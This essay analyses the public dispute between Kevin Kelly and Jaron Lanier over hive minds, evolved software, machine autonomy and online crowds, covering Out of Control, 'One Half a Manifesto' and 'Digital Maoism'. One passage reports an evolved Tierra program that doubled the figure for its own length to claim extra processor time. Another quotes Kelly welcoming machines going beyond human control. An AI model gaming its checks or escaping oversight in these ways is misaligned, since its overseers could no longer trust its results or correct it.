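# Kevin Kelly and Jaron Lanier's Dispute over Machine Intelligence and Hive Minds

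## What Kelly believed about hives and evolving machines before 2000

Kevin Kelly and Jaron Lanier are American writers on technology who have disagreed in public since 2000 about whether computers, and crowds of people connected by computers, can have minds of their own. Lanier's essay "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) opened the dispute by arguing against the view that people and nature are fundamentally forms of computation and that computers will soon surpass us. His "Digital Maoism" (2006) attacked faith in anonymous online crowds. Kelly answered both essays. He had already set out most of the disputed ideas in *Out of Control* (1994), a book about bees, ecosystems, robots and networks.

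Kelly, born in 1952, is an editor who also keeps bees. In the 1980s he edited the *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the counterculture, and helped found the WELL, an early online community. He was the founding executive editor of *Wired* and held the post until 1999. Lanier, born in 1960, is a computer scientist and musician. In 1985 he and Thomas Zimmerman left the games company Atari to found VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles and gloves. In the late 1990s he worked on Internet2, a research network for universities. The two men were friends, and Lanier was part of the culture he criticised.

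They argued on Edge.org, a website that John Brockman edits and publishes. It grew out of the Reality Club, an informal circle that met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and living rooms. Members presented their work knowing that the others would challenge it. *About Edge.org*, the site's own history, describes the talk as rigorous and sometimes impolite, but not ad hominem. In 1996 the club moved online, where "Reality Club" came to mean the section in which invited contributors answer an essay. The participants in this debate about anonymous crowds were therefore chosen by an editor. The current version of *About Edge.org* also includes a belief close to Kelly's, that very complex systems, from brains to the biosphere, evolved and had no designer.

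Kelly's book was published in 1994, though some reference works give 1992. A notice for the first edition gives the date as 21 June 1994, and Melanie Mitchell (1995), a complexity researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, also lists it under 1994 in her review for *Technology Review*. The book's text also suggests the later year. In it Kelly wrote of 17 million computers on the internet, and in a magazine essay of May 1994 he gave the same number for users, crediting it to an estimate from the year before.

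### The hive mind

Kelly wrote the opening of *Out of Control* inside a sealed glass capsule in Arizona, a test module where plants, soil microbes and machinery together recycled his air and water. Neither the plants nor the machines could have kept him alive alone. He saw the capsule as a small model of a general change in which engineers were borrowing the methods of living things and biologists were starting to engineer life. He thought engineers had little choice, because human-made systems had become so complicated that only biology offered a way to manage them.

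The beehive was his main example of such a method. When a swarm of honeybees leaves home, the workers, not the queen, choose where it will settle. A few scouts inspect hollow trees and wall cavities, then return and dance on the surface of the resting swarm, more vigorously for a better site. Other bees visit the sites with the liveliest dances and, if they agree, join in. Their dancing draws still more bees, until the swarm is dancing for only one site. The swarm can compare sites this way even though almost no bees except the scouts have seen more than one.

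A hive mind is a group whose members follow simple local rules and together produce behaviour that no member plans or understands. Its order is bottom-up, arising from many small uncoordinated acts, rather than top-down, imposed by a designer, editor or authority. In *The Electronic Hive*, an essay for *Harper's Magazine*, Kelly (1994) wrote that a single bee's brain has a memory of six days, while the hive as a whole has one of three months, twice the life of an average bee.

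Computers could imitate the effect. The computer scientist Craig Reynolds worked out flocking rules that animators used for the bats in the film *Batman Returns*. The bats formed a flock because each one avoided collisions, kept up with its neighbours and did not stray too far, without any rule describing the flock as a whole.

Kelly's human example came from a 1991 conference of computer-graphics specialists in Las Vegas. Just under 5,000 people held cardboard wands, red on one side and green on the other. A camera at the back of the hall fed computers running software by the graphics programmer Loren Carpenter, which displayed each wand as a coloured dot on a large screen. The software also counted the colours and used the count to control a game. Carpenter loaded Pong, the early video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and gave each half of the hall one paddle. Showing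 red moved the paddle up and showing green moved it down. Each paddle followed the average of its half of the hall, so each player had one vote among roughly 2,500. Kelly reported in *Out of Control* that the crowd played reasonably well from the start and adjusted within a second or two when Carpenter sped up the ball.

Carpenter then drew a circle on a map of the seats and asked for a green "5" inside it. Nobody was told which colour to show. People guessed whether their seats lay on the figure, watched the screen and corrected themselves, and the numeral appeared. The crowd did worse with a flight simulator. One half of the hall controlled the plane's roll and the other half its pitch, and the plane twice came in crooked, so the crowd had to abandon the landing and pull up, which it did safely both times. Kelly attributed the trouble to delay. A plane banks some time after the pilot moves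 the controls, so the crowd kept correcting errors it had already corrected. After the second attempt, the crowd rolled the plane through a full circle without anyone proposing it.

Mitchell retold this story as a success in controlling the simulator, which overstates how well the landings went. Even the Pong game is weaker evidence for a hive mind than Kelly's account suggests. He gave no score and no comparison with a single player. Carpenter chose the games, divided the hall and wrote the software that took the average, so a good part of the order came from him rather than from the crowd. The players also knew the goal and could see the overall result, which Kelly pointed out that birds in a flock cannot see. He wrote that the crowd pulled the plane up "without lateral communication", shortly after describing factions who shouted "Green, green, green!" and "More red!" across the hall.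 The evening supports the narrower claim that thousands of people can steer by averaging when they all see the result immediately, but do badly when it comes late.

### What a swarm costs

Kelly defined a "swarm system" by four features: no imposed central control, members that act on their own, dense connections between members, and members that influence one another in loops. He contrasted swarms with clocks and assembly lines, where steps follow a fixed order, and held that every real system lies somewhere between these extremes. He credited swarms with five benefits. They adapt to unforeseen conditions, they can evolve, and they survive the loss of parts because many members do the same work. Their order can also produce more order, as wealth creates more wealth. Finally, they generate novelty, since small causes can have large effects and the members can combine in countless ways.

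In the same chapter of *Out of Control*, he also listed five disadvantages. He called them "apparent" in the heading, but most of them seem real.

- Swarms are not optimal. They duplicate effort and waste resources, like a frog that lays thousands of eggs for a couple of surviving young. Prices in a market dampen the waste without ending it.
- Nobody can control them. At best a person can guide a swarm as a shepherd drives a herd, by applying force at a few crucial points. Where emergence appears, Kelly wrote, human control disappears.
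- Nobody can predict them. Surprises are fun in a video game. In air-traffic control, he remarked, they would be a national emergency.
- Nobody can fully understand them. If A causes B while B causes A, and thousands of such loops cross, the true cause of an event is out of reach. People can grow and improve tomatoes without knowing exactly how a tomato cell works, but Kelly added that we are responsible for a system whether we understand it or not.
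- They are slow to start. The layers of a complex swarm need time to settle before it does useful work, and he expected people to find this the hardest lesson of all.

Kelly had conceded all of this six years before Lanier's first essay. He therefore recommended "clockware" for jobs that demand control and "swarmware" for jobs that demand adaptability. Most jobs need some of both, so the best tool will usually be a hybrid. He guessed that the builders of autonomous robots would give up some adaptability to stop the machines from going off on their own. His call in 2006 for some top-down control over online crowds therefore had a precedent in his own book. But Kelly offered no way to work out how much control a given job needs, and much of the later quarrel about crowds was over how much control they needed.

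### Artificial evolution

A hive shows how simple parts can act together under good rules. Kelly looked to evolution to explain where good rules come from. He regarded it as a procedure that can run on a computer as well as in a forest: copy something, let the copies vary, keep the ones that do best, and repeat. His most detailed example was Tierra, a program by Tom Ray, a tropical ecologist who studied computer manuals so he could write it.

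Ray built a simulated computer inside a real one, so that nothing in it could escape or crash the real machine. Into its memory he put one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which found a free block of memory and wrote a copy of itself there. The system occasionally changed a random bit, so about a tenth of the copies differed slightly from the original. Programmers had warned Ray that random changes would break the code, and many did. A routine called the Reaper deleted the most defective programs, along with the oldest. Among the survivors, shorter programs needed less processor time to copy themselves, so they left more copies and became more common in the next round.

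A variant of 79 instructions soon outpaced the ancestor. A parasite of only 45 instructions then appeared, which lacked the code for copying and used its neighbours' code instead. Its numbers rose and fell with those of its hosts. Ray had hoped that evolution might get an independent program down to about 75 instructions, but after one overnight run he found one with 22. A student at MIT who tried to match it by hand got no lower than 31, according to *Out of Control*. In 1992 *Messenger*, a magazine of Ray's university in Delaware, reported an almost sixfold gain in speed.

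"What humans can't engineer, evolution can", Kelly concluded. One student's failed attempt is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and Kelly's other main example does not quite support it. Danny Hillis led the group that built the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors. According to *Out of Control*, he filled it with random programs and selected those that were best at sorting numbers. After ten thousand generations, the programs were nearly as short as the best human ones. Hillis then let the test lists evolve as well, so that they became harder to sort as the programs improved. This produced better sorters, but the best of them was still one step longer than the human record.

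Both experiments also had an advantage over much engineering, because the computer could check immediately and without help whether a program copied itself or sorted a list. The danger of such a check is that a program can satisfy it without serving its purpose, as another run of Tierra showed. Ray had changed the rules to give programs processor time in proportion to their size, so that neither large nor small programs would be favoured. About 11 billion cycles later, a program of 36 instructions evolved that doubled the figure for its own length and so received the processor time due to a program of 72.

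Kelly worried instead about speed. He told Ray that nature runs vastly more trials at once than any computer and still takes an enormous amount of time. Ray shared the worry, but replied that a generation of his programs lasted a fraction of a second and that he could raise the mutation rate at will. Kelly was less enthusiastic about neural networks, programs loosely modelled on webs of brain cells. He wrote that they had achieved "only limited success" and that the hope of reason assembling itself from enough linked neurons had "vanished as soon as they tried it".

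### Growing machines and letting them go

Kelly still thought evolution was the most likely route to a thinking machine. In *Out of Control*, he acknowledged that nobody had yet built an artificial intelligence, but wrote, "We can grow rather than make them." He thought unaided engineering had reached its limit, with software already running to tens of millions of lines. The book closes with his "Nine Laws of God". One is that a complex system works only if it began as a simple system that worked. Another is to control from the bottom up, because, he argued, problems in a large network move too fast and too widely for any central authority, so "only a mob can steer".

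People who grow a machine instead of designing it must expect behaviour that nobody intended. Kelly went further in the chapter of *Out of Control* on simulated worlds, where he wrote that people who want to create a creative creature have to turn over control to it. His first chapter, *The Made and the Born* (reprinted by the website Next Nature in 2007), ends with the prediction that our machines will become autonomous, adaptable and creative, and consequently out of our control. "I think that's a great bargain", he added. He argued well that adaptability requires giving up control, but he gave much less argument that the exchange is a good one. In two of his own examples, air traffic and robots, he preferred to keep control.

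Mitchell expected biologically inspired methods to be the future of computing, and she thought Kelly's reporting on them was the best part of the book. But she found his philosophy vague and almost mystical. She objected that he marvelled at life emerging from swarms in a way beyond understanding, when the job of science is to find out how it emerges. His faith in evolution reminded her of early promises that machines would think within ten years, which had ended in disappointment.

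Kelly wrote in *Out of Control* that organisms and manufactured systems "really are, and have always been, of one being", and that no logic except "bio-logic" can assemble a thinking device. He told *The Independent* that he had wanted to take evolution out of biology and show that it can move into computers, and the newspaper added that he considered evolution a kind of hive-mind computation. Lanier would criticize this philosophy too, charging Kelly with seeing reality as one large Darwinian program.

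In his *Harper's* essay, Kelly described the internet as an "emergent self-governing intelligence" and its users as "mere neurons", who would fail to understand, control or even perceive much of what emerged from their connection. But he argued that networked computers gave power to small players and weakened central authority, so George Orwell had been wrong about them in *1984*, and people who use them become "more human, not less so".

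## The 2000 dispute over cybernetic totalism

Lanier published his objections on Edge in September 2000 and addressed them to the site's contributors, many of whom he held responsible for the ideas he disliked. Edge now dates the essay 10 November, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had commented on it by 25 September, according to *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's reply on Edge. Kelly's old magazine, *Wired*, also printed the essay in December. Its subtitle there was "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", according to *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), notes on the essay by the discussion group Emergent Epistemology Salon.

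Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of six beliefs. In plain words, they are:

1. Information processing gives the best and final account of reality.
2. People are nothing more than patterns of information.
3. Subjective experience is either unreal or a side effect that does not matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best account of all creativity and culture.
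5. Moore's law will make computers better in kind as well as faster. The law is the observed pattern by which computing power for a given cost doubled about every eighteen months to two years.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, life and matter will become as changeable as software, and computers will overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

Cybernetics began as the study of feedback, as in a thermostat or the steering of a ship. Lanier admired it as a metaphor but objected to people who treated it as the only one. He called his essay half a manifesto because it left out the half that would have praised the computer culture he enjoyed. He asked readers to judge his case against the sixth belief separately from his more provocative views on the other five.

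Lanier's arguments about evolution and software, if sound, make intelligent machines less likely. His points about Turing's test, moral standing and autonomy concern the harm people do by believing in such machines, whether or not anyone can build them.

### Code as a metaphor

Lanier discussed Kelly under the fourth belief. He wrote that some of the most dramatic forecasts of a Darwinian future for machines had come from writers rather than scientists or engineers. He named Kelly and Robert Wright, who wrote *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny*, as writers "entranced with broadened interpretations of Darwin". He said that in their works, reality is "a big computer program running the Darwin algorithm", perhaps headed for some sort of destiny.

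The remark about destiny fits Wright's subtitle better than Kelly's views, since Kelly had insisted in *Out of Control* that nobody can predict a swarm. The rest is an unfriendly but fair summary of what Kelly had written about evolution and machines.

Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists Kelly among the respondents and among those Lanier answered in a second instalment. In *Artificial Stupidity*, the *Salon* journalist Damien Cave quoted Kelly's reply that, for now, "almost anything we examine will yield up new insights" if we imagine it as computer code.

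In that sentence Kelly addresses the first belief, but he defends something Lanier had not attacked. Lanier had already granted that it can be beautiful to think of a person as a gene's way of copying itself. He complained that his friends "confuse the viability of a perspective with its triumphant superiority". Kelly claimed only that the perspective is fruitful, and he hedged even that with "almost". The two men would disagree outright only if Kelly held that things really are code. He came closer to that view in "God Is the Machine", on the universe as computation, which *Wired* published in December 2002. It appeared two years after the exchange, so it is evidence of his later thinking rather than of what he told Lanier.

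Lanier had two arguments against the stronger view. First, he argued that real computers do not behave like the ideal computers of theory. They break for reasons people cannot always work out, so people fool themselves if they think that digitising something means they understand it. Second, he argued that a computer counts as a computer only within a culture that uses it as one. Martians, he suggested, might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. If so, it is hard to see how a universe could compute with nobody to interpret it. But a patient Martian could discover that each key on the Macintosh changes its internal state in a regular way, which no heater would match. Lanier admitted that such disputes depend partly on taste and faith.

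Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for The American Prospect, thought its most distinctive part was its objection to any single, all-encompassing theory. He complained that respondents had skipped over this objection to quibble about practical matters. Kelly's sentence, however, did touch on it.

### The missing wheel

Kelly had concluded from Tom Ray's evolving programs that evolution can do what human engineers cannot. Lanier accepted natural selection but doubted that it could write good software. He argued that evolution is brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategising. It works by small changes, each of which must do well enough to survive, so it has great trouble reaching a better design when the steps in between are worse. In the same way, a walker who only ever steps uphill ends on the nearest hilltop, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Lanier pointed out that evolution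 has produced marvellous feet, fins and claws, but it was people who came up with the wheel. No animal has wheels, though many live where wheels would help.

The wheel is a weaker example than it looks, because many bacteria swim by spinning a filament on a rotary motor, so evolution did produce rotation at a microscopic scale. An animal's wheel would also need blood and nerves to cross a freely turning joint, which may be a problem with flesh rather than with evolution as a way of searching. Lanier partly conceded this when he allowed that hands may have had access to different inventions than DNA did. He thought it was too early to be sure, but suggested that the brain may do something in rational thought that arose by evolution but that no competition among random ideas can explain.

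Kelly's examples only partly fit Lanier's distinction. Ray's ever shorter programs and Danny Hillis's sorting programs were examples of optimisation. But nobody had written Ray's parasites, so evolution inside a computer can do more than refine what a programmer puts in.

Lanier's better evidence was the field's record. Researchers around the world had spent more than a decade trying to evolve software, and he had enjoyed taking part. He had seen impressive isolated results, but nothing that would improve software in general. This was evidence against the methods of the time, though not against every method that might follow.

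Lanier also objected to the loss of understanding. Many of the people he talked to in artificial intelligence hoped software would evolve to do various things, and they hardly seemed to care how it would work. He asked whether computer scientists were ready to abandon the Enlightenment's faith in rational understanding. Kelly had accepted the loss six years earlier. No experiment could settle this part of their dispute, because Kelly would have considered a working machine that nobody understood a success, while Lanier would have considered it half a success at best.

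### Software that breaks before it bends

Lanier argued that faster hardware would not necessarily supply intelligence if evolution could not, because hardware was improving exponentially and software was not. He blamed "brittleness", his word for software's tendency to fail outright at a small error instead of degrading gradually. He told Cave that he had spent a lot of time in his twenties trying to make something free of it, and had failed.

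His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. In 2000, on a far better laptop, he had to let it run overnight. If computer speed doubled every eighteen months, the newer machine should have been about a hundred times faster. If "overnight" means eight hours, the indexing then took about eight hundred times as much computation.

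Lanier gave several causes. In many programs, the work grows faster than the data. For instance, a program that compares every file with every other does about four times the work when the number of files doubles. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and in this case disks had grown faster than the connections that carry their data. Large programs fill up with old code, and pieces written for different purposes conflict in subtle ways. Programmers also have little time to plan ahead and make the next programmer's work easier, because they are rushing to release new versions for faster chips.

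Lanier's indexing story illustrates the disk bottleneck well, but it does not show that software had become worse, because he did not say how many more files the newer laptop held. He acknowledged that he was "not being entirely fair", since speech recognition and translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that one fast-changing part of a computer would fix the rest. For example, a neural network might run on an ordinary operating system until faster chips made it capable of rewriting that system. Lanier answered that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He presented this trade-off only as a possibility, and he was right to be cautious, because the limits of germs are weak evidence about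 those of a neural network.

Lanier also worded his main conclusion carefully, saying he saw no evidence that Moore's law would outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Cave's blunter version was that code could not keep up with processing power and never would. Only Lanier's version follows from the arguments, and it allows that new achievements could overcome the problems. But later in the essay, Lanier wrote that computers would not become virtuoso engineers if the last half-century of software was a guide to the next, and that forecast has held up poorly.

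Lanier distrusted extrapolation from past trends when other people did it. Kurzweil had traced the growth of computing back to mechanical calculators and projected it forward to a "singularity" around 2025. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, which accompanied his answers to the respondents, Lanier (2000) suspected that Kurzweil had picked the points that fitted the curve. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failures on Mars, and argue that space exploration was winding down. Lanier added that dinosaurs once grew larger and larger but did not become as big as the universe. The same warning applies to his own forecast, since the fifty-year trend of disappointing software could end too.

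George Dyson, who wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, welcomed bad software. In a reply that McCarty (2000) quoted at length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, he recalled John von Neumann's work on building reliable organisms from unreliable components, and argued that it makes no difference whether the hardware or the code is unreliable. He saw "lousy code" as a primordial soup that was pushing computers towards the fault-tolerant methods of molecular biology. This is close to Kelly's case for the redundancy of swarms. But redundancy helps only when the parts fail independently, and identical copies of a faulty program tend to fail together.

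### People who lower themselves to the machine

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Lanier took Turing to mean that a machine that fools the judge has earned the moral and intellectual status of a person. That goes beyond Turing, who offered the test as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Lanier also pointed out that a machine may pass because it has become more like a person, or because the person has become less intelligent and "less human-like". This point does not depend on his reading of Turing.

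Lanier thought people were already lowering themselves in this way. Americans took out loans they did not need because the programs that set their credit ratings gave better ratings to people with a history of borrowing. "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart", he wrote. He added that people still trusted the ratings even though personal bankruptcies had soared during a time of prosperity and very low unemployment.

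The logical point is sound, but an experimenter can tell the two explanations apart, for instance by testing how well the same judge recognises human beings. In the credit example, a borrower who tries to get a good rating is giving way to an institution with power over her, as she would to a clerk with a rigid rule book. She does not mistake the program for a person, so the example does not support Lanier's conclusion that there is "no epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of bad software. Kurzweil objected to another of Lanier's examples, the annual Turing contest, which Lanier expected a program to win within years. In Edge's text of his reply, Kurzweil called the contest a "narrow" test because it limited conversations to set subjects, which Turing's test did not.

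Lanier himself suggested a more modest reading, that people who believe in artificial intelligence are more likely to put up with bad software. His evidence was mostly his irritation with Microsoft Word, which kept capitalising the "i" when he typed "tele-i", short for the tele-immersion project he was leading. He told Cave that such features came from programmers' fantasy that computers were turning into creatures. He may have been right about some programmers, but a company can also add such a feature because it expects customers to like it.

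Lanier could have applied this argument to Kelly's hive minds in 2000, but he did not. The players in Las Vegas had reduced themselves to coloured dots for a program to average. Before crediting the result to a group mind, one would need to ask how much each player gave up to take part.

Lanier also considered how people should treat machines, regardless of what the machines can do. He asked readers to imagine a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around himself or herself. Things inside the circle deserve empathy, respect and rights as approximate equals, and things outside it matter less. Lanier placed computers outside for practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but he wrote that the choice ultimately rested on his particular faith, because he did not think reason alone could settle it. He had argued the point for years with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, according to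 Lanier, called experience an illusion that arises when one part of a machine models the rest. Lanier replied that an illusion is itself an experience.

Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. Computers could already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of them, in great detail, and Kurzweil wanted to know where in that progression Lanier would stop. Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Kurzweil's question is awkward for anyone who claims to have found the exact boundary between brains and machines, which Lanier did not. But because Lanier appealed to faith, he had no way to answer someone whose own faith puts computers inside the circle.

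Lanier was more persuasive about human judgement. He wrote that people would be as reliable in assessing superhuman machines as they are in assessing their pet dogs' traits, and he invited doubters to visit a dog show. This is a good reason to be wary when Kelly calls the internet an "emergent self-governing intelligence". But it also helps Kelly's side, because people who imagine minds that aren't there may also overlook a real one.

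### Who answers for an autonomous machine

Kelly had welcomed the prospect of autonomous machines as "a great bargain". Lanier contradicted him in his conclusion: "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." He argued that individual people who do specific things will be responsible for whatever happens, and that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

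He illustrated this with the fear that nanobots, microscopic robots, would take over the world. They might run old software, in which case little would change. They might evolve as slowly as natural organisms and do nothing much for millions of years. Or they might soon do new things but depend on people. In every case, he concluded, humans would remain in control. But he left out the case his opponents had in mind, in which the robots soon do new things without depending on anyone. Only his argument about software rules out that case, so his conclusion would no longer be justified if better software arrived.

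The moral claim does not depend on the nanobots. Someone who releases a machine that nobody can predict is responsible for releasing it, and Kelly had said much the same. Lanier's "no difference" still goes too far, because a machine can do things that nobody ordered or foresaw, even when its maker is to blame for them.

The two men disagreed about whether people should give up control of things they are responsible for. Kelly often thought the gain in adaptability was worth it. Lanier wanted computer scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath. He told Cave that programmers should not sacrifice today's users to the project of making computers autonomous, just as a doctor may not sacrifice a patient to the progress of medicine.

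Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the totalists were hopelessly wrong, or dangerous because they might succeed. In the passage McCarty quoted, Dennett suggested that the best reading was that they were wrong, but that people who took them seriously would end up creating something else that was evil. He was less patient elsewhere in his answer, telling Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to," according to Du Pasquier (2002) in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*.

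Dennett's reading fits the essay. Lanier expected bad software to keep coming advances in biotechnology expensive, so that only the very rich might buy something close to immortality and almost become a separate species. He knew this was speculation, but the credit-rating programs were already in use. He thought them "pathetically simplistic", yet people arranged their financial lives to get good ratings from them.

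## The 2006 dispute over Wikipedia and the hive mind

Lanier's second essay was partly a response to a website that Kelly had praised. In early 2006 Kelly was getting much of his news from sites such as Digg and Reddit, where readers submit links and vote on them, and a formula turns the votes into a ranking. In *Consensus Web Filters* (2006), a review for his own site, Cool Tools, he predicted that somebody would combine these lists into one. The next day Thomas Marban wrote to him from Austria that he had already built such a site, called popurls. It put headlines from 15 sites like Digg and Reddit on a single page, along with popular pictures and videos. In *PopUrls* (2006), Kelly wrote that he no longer needed to read Digg, Reddit and the rest directly, and concluded that "there's no better way to watch the hive mind".

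In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) quoted that sentence and replied that the hive mind is "for the most part stupid and boring". On 27 May, two days before Edge published the essay, he had compared popurls with the day's news. He found nothing on popurls about a newly announced experimental approach to diabetes that might prevent nerve damage, but he did find a story about a student who had set a record for eating ice cream and suffered a terrible headache. Mainstream news sources led with a serious earthquake in Java. Popurls had a few buried mentions, which Lanier traced back through the layers of sites to professional writers and editors who signed their work.

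Lanier tested only one site on one day. Quentin Hardy, a bureau chief at *Forbes*, wrote in *Responses to Jaron Lanier's essay* (2006), Edge's collection of replies, that he read three newspapers a day and had missed the diabetes story too. But the test was fair, because Kelly had recommended such sites as a quick way to read what was happening in the world. Kelly had also praised them for turning up interesting stories that would never make a front page, a claim Lanier did not test.

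### What gets lost in aggregation

Popurls is an aggregator, a website that selects or ranks material from other sites, often by algorithm. Lanier saw such sites as competing to be the most "Meta", the highest layer that takes in all the others. He did not object to early Yahoo, to Google as it was at the time, or to Boing Boing, a blog whose named editors gathered material from other blogs. But he could find no person who took responsibility for what appeared on Digg and Reddit. He thought one layer of ranking did little harm to authorship, but that many layers could create "a meaningless murk".

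Clay Shirky, a New York University lecturer who helped Edge organise the replies, objected that popurls had no ranking algorithm of its own. It only displayed other sites' streams of headlines, as Kelly's review had also made clear. Popurls therefore obscured less than Lanier supposed, but its readers still saw headlines that anonymous voters and several formulas had already sorted.

Lanier's larger target was what he called online collectivism, the belief that an anonymous online crowd is wiser than the individuals in it. His first example was his own Wikipedia entry, which identified him as a film director. He had made one experimental short film about fifteen years earlier and hoped nobody would ever see it again. Whenever the claim was removed, somebody put it back within a day, and reporters had twice asked him about his film career. He wrote that the same claim would make sense on an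 ironic website devoted to destroying cinema, because readers would know who was speaking and why. He valued a text as the expression of a personality, so accuracy alone would not have satisfied him in an encyclopedia.

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, researchers at IBM, checked the edit history of Lanier's entry. Somebody without a user name had inserted increasingly frustrated complaints into the article itself, including "This is Jaron — really", and another reader had apparently taken the writer for a vandal. Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether Lanier would expect Britannica's editors to accept corrections from a random Hotmail address. They also pointed out that many articles have a "talk page", where editors argue about the text and usually sign their comments. On Lanier's talk page, one editor had already cited his essay and suggested removing the mention of filmmaking, and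 another had agreed. Wikipedia's readers could therefore find much of the context that Lanier found missing, but only if they knew where to look, which the reporters who asked about his films apparently did not.

Lanier saw the same habit in large organisations. Clients who once hired him to test or propose an idea now asked him to fill out surveys or adjust the wording of a collective essay, for the same fee. He thought they liked this method because nobody had to risk being wrong, and he had seen it strip the nuance from people's opinions. Hardy suspected that wealthy clients wanted to control the new tools rather than let the tools change them. If so, their dull results are weak evidence about crowds elsewhere. Lanier also worried about money. He said, "The aggregator is richer than the aggregated," meaning that Google News had a more secure future than the reporters who produced most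 of its content.

In 2000 Lanier had argued that people make machines look intelligent by lowering their own standards, and he now said the same of crowds. People become "uncritical and dim", he wrote, to make an aggregator seem coherent. He feared that people who believed a mind existed somewhere on the internet would expect less of individuals, whom he saw as the real source of the internet's value. He did not want to debate whether such a mind existed.

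George Dyson, who had welcomed bad software in 2000, replied that Lanier's own thoughts came from layers of anonymous neurons. "All intelligence is collective", he wrote, though he agreed that not all collectives are intelligent. Dyson was right that a mind can arise from mindless parts. But neurons produce thought because of how they are connected, and he gave no reason to think that voting on links connects people similarly.

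### When a crowd is smart

Lanier granted that crowds can be brilliant, citing a demonstration that business schools give to new students. Each student guesses how many jellybeans are in a large jar. The guesses vary widely, but their average is usually very accurate.

Averaging a crowd's guesses works because the errors cancel out. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 beans and four students guess 600, 900, 1,100 and 1,400. Two guesses are too low and two are too high by the same amounts, so the average is exactly 1,000, which is closer than any single guess. Now suppose the beans are packed more tightly than they look, and every guess is 200 lower. The average falls to 800, and the student who now guesses 900 does better than the crowd. Adding more students would not help if they all made the same mistake.

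Lanier proposed three conditions under which a crowd is more likely to be smart:

1. The crowd does not set its own question.
2. A simple result, such as a single number, can show how good the answer is.
3. Individuals control the quality of the information that reaches the crowd.

If any one of these conditions fails, he wrote, the crowd becomes unreliable or worse. The jar meets the first two, since a teacher fills it and anyone can count the beans. Kelly's crowd in Las Vegas also met them, because Loren Carpenter chose the game and the score showed how well each side was playing. Neither example illustrates the third condition, because the students could see the jar and the players could see the screen directly. Lanier illustrated it with elections and markets, where reporters and product reviewers with reputations to protect inform everyone else. They can correct a mistake that the whole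 crowd shares, but they can also cause one if they are all wrong together.

Because of these conditions, Lanier trusted a market to set a price but not to invent the product. Entrepreneurs ask the question, and the crowd of buyers answers it. When a crowd designs something itself, the result is design by committee. He thought free software programmers were good at web servers, which either work or do not, but hopeless at user interfaces, which require taste. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and Boing Boing editor, disagreed, citing Firefox and Ubuntu Linux as free software with beautiful interfaces.

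Lanier also wanted to limit how fast a crowd could change its mind. He argued that elections and courts act on public opinion like a low-pass filter in electronics, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. If a wiki controlled the tax code, he argued, people would fight endlessly over its wording. Slower procedures also make hasty changes less likely to pile up in the same direction. Wikipedia had recently added a crude filter of this kind to entries such as the one on George W. Bush by limiting how often one person could remove other people's text.

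This kind of filter steadies an opinion but doesn't make it true, so it would not help the students whose average was 800. Lanier also recognised the opposite problem, that a crowd can be on the right track but too slow. He expected markets to respond to global warming eventually, for instance through higher insurance rates, but not in time, so political intervention would be necessary.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

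In December 2005, the journal *Nature* published a comparison in which Wikipedia did fairly well. Wikipedia should be unreliable by Lanier's conditions, because its contributors choose their own subjects and no single number shows whether an article is good.

*Nature*'s news staff chose topics from a wide range of sciences and took an article on each from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. They sent 50 pairs to independent experts without identifying the sources, and received 42 usable reviews. From these they counted 162 factual errors, important omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, gave the results by topic. Britannica did better on 22, Wikipedia on 10, and they tied on 10.

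Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction from *Nature* in March 2006. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), the company pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies than Britannica, although *Nature* had claimed in its headline that Wikipedia came close. It also objected to the material that reviewers had received. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and listed omissions. Another read a chemistry text on the aldol reaction that *Nature* had pieced together from two articles. Some texts came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. *Nature* had also accepted the reviewers' criticisms without checking them, and the company said dozens were wrong or only matters of opinion.

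Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its editors conceded that they had not checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that any mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias alike, because the reviewers did not know which one they were reading. The editors had used excerpts from both to keep the lengths comparable, and had taken whatever Britannica's website offered on each topic.

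Blind review is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked claims, though some reviewers may have guessed the source from the style. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about excerpts, because a reviewer who sees a small part of a long article will find more omissions. If *Nature* cut Britannica's articles more heavily than Wikipedia's, blind review would not have corrected the imbalance, and Britannica's real lead was larger than the error count indicates.

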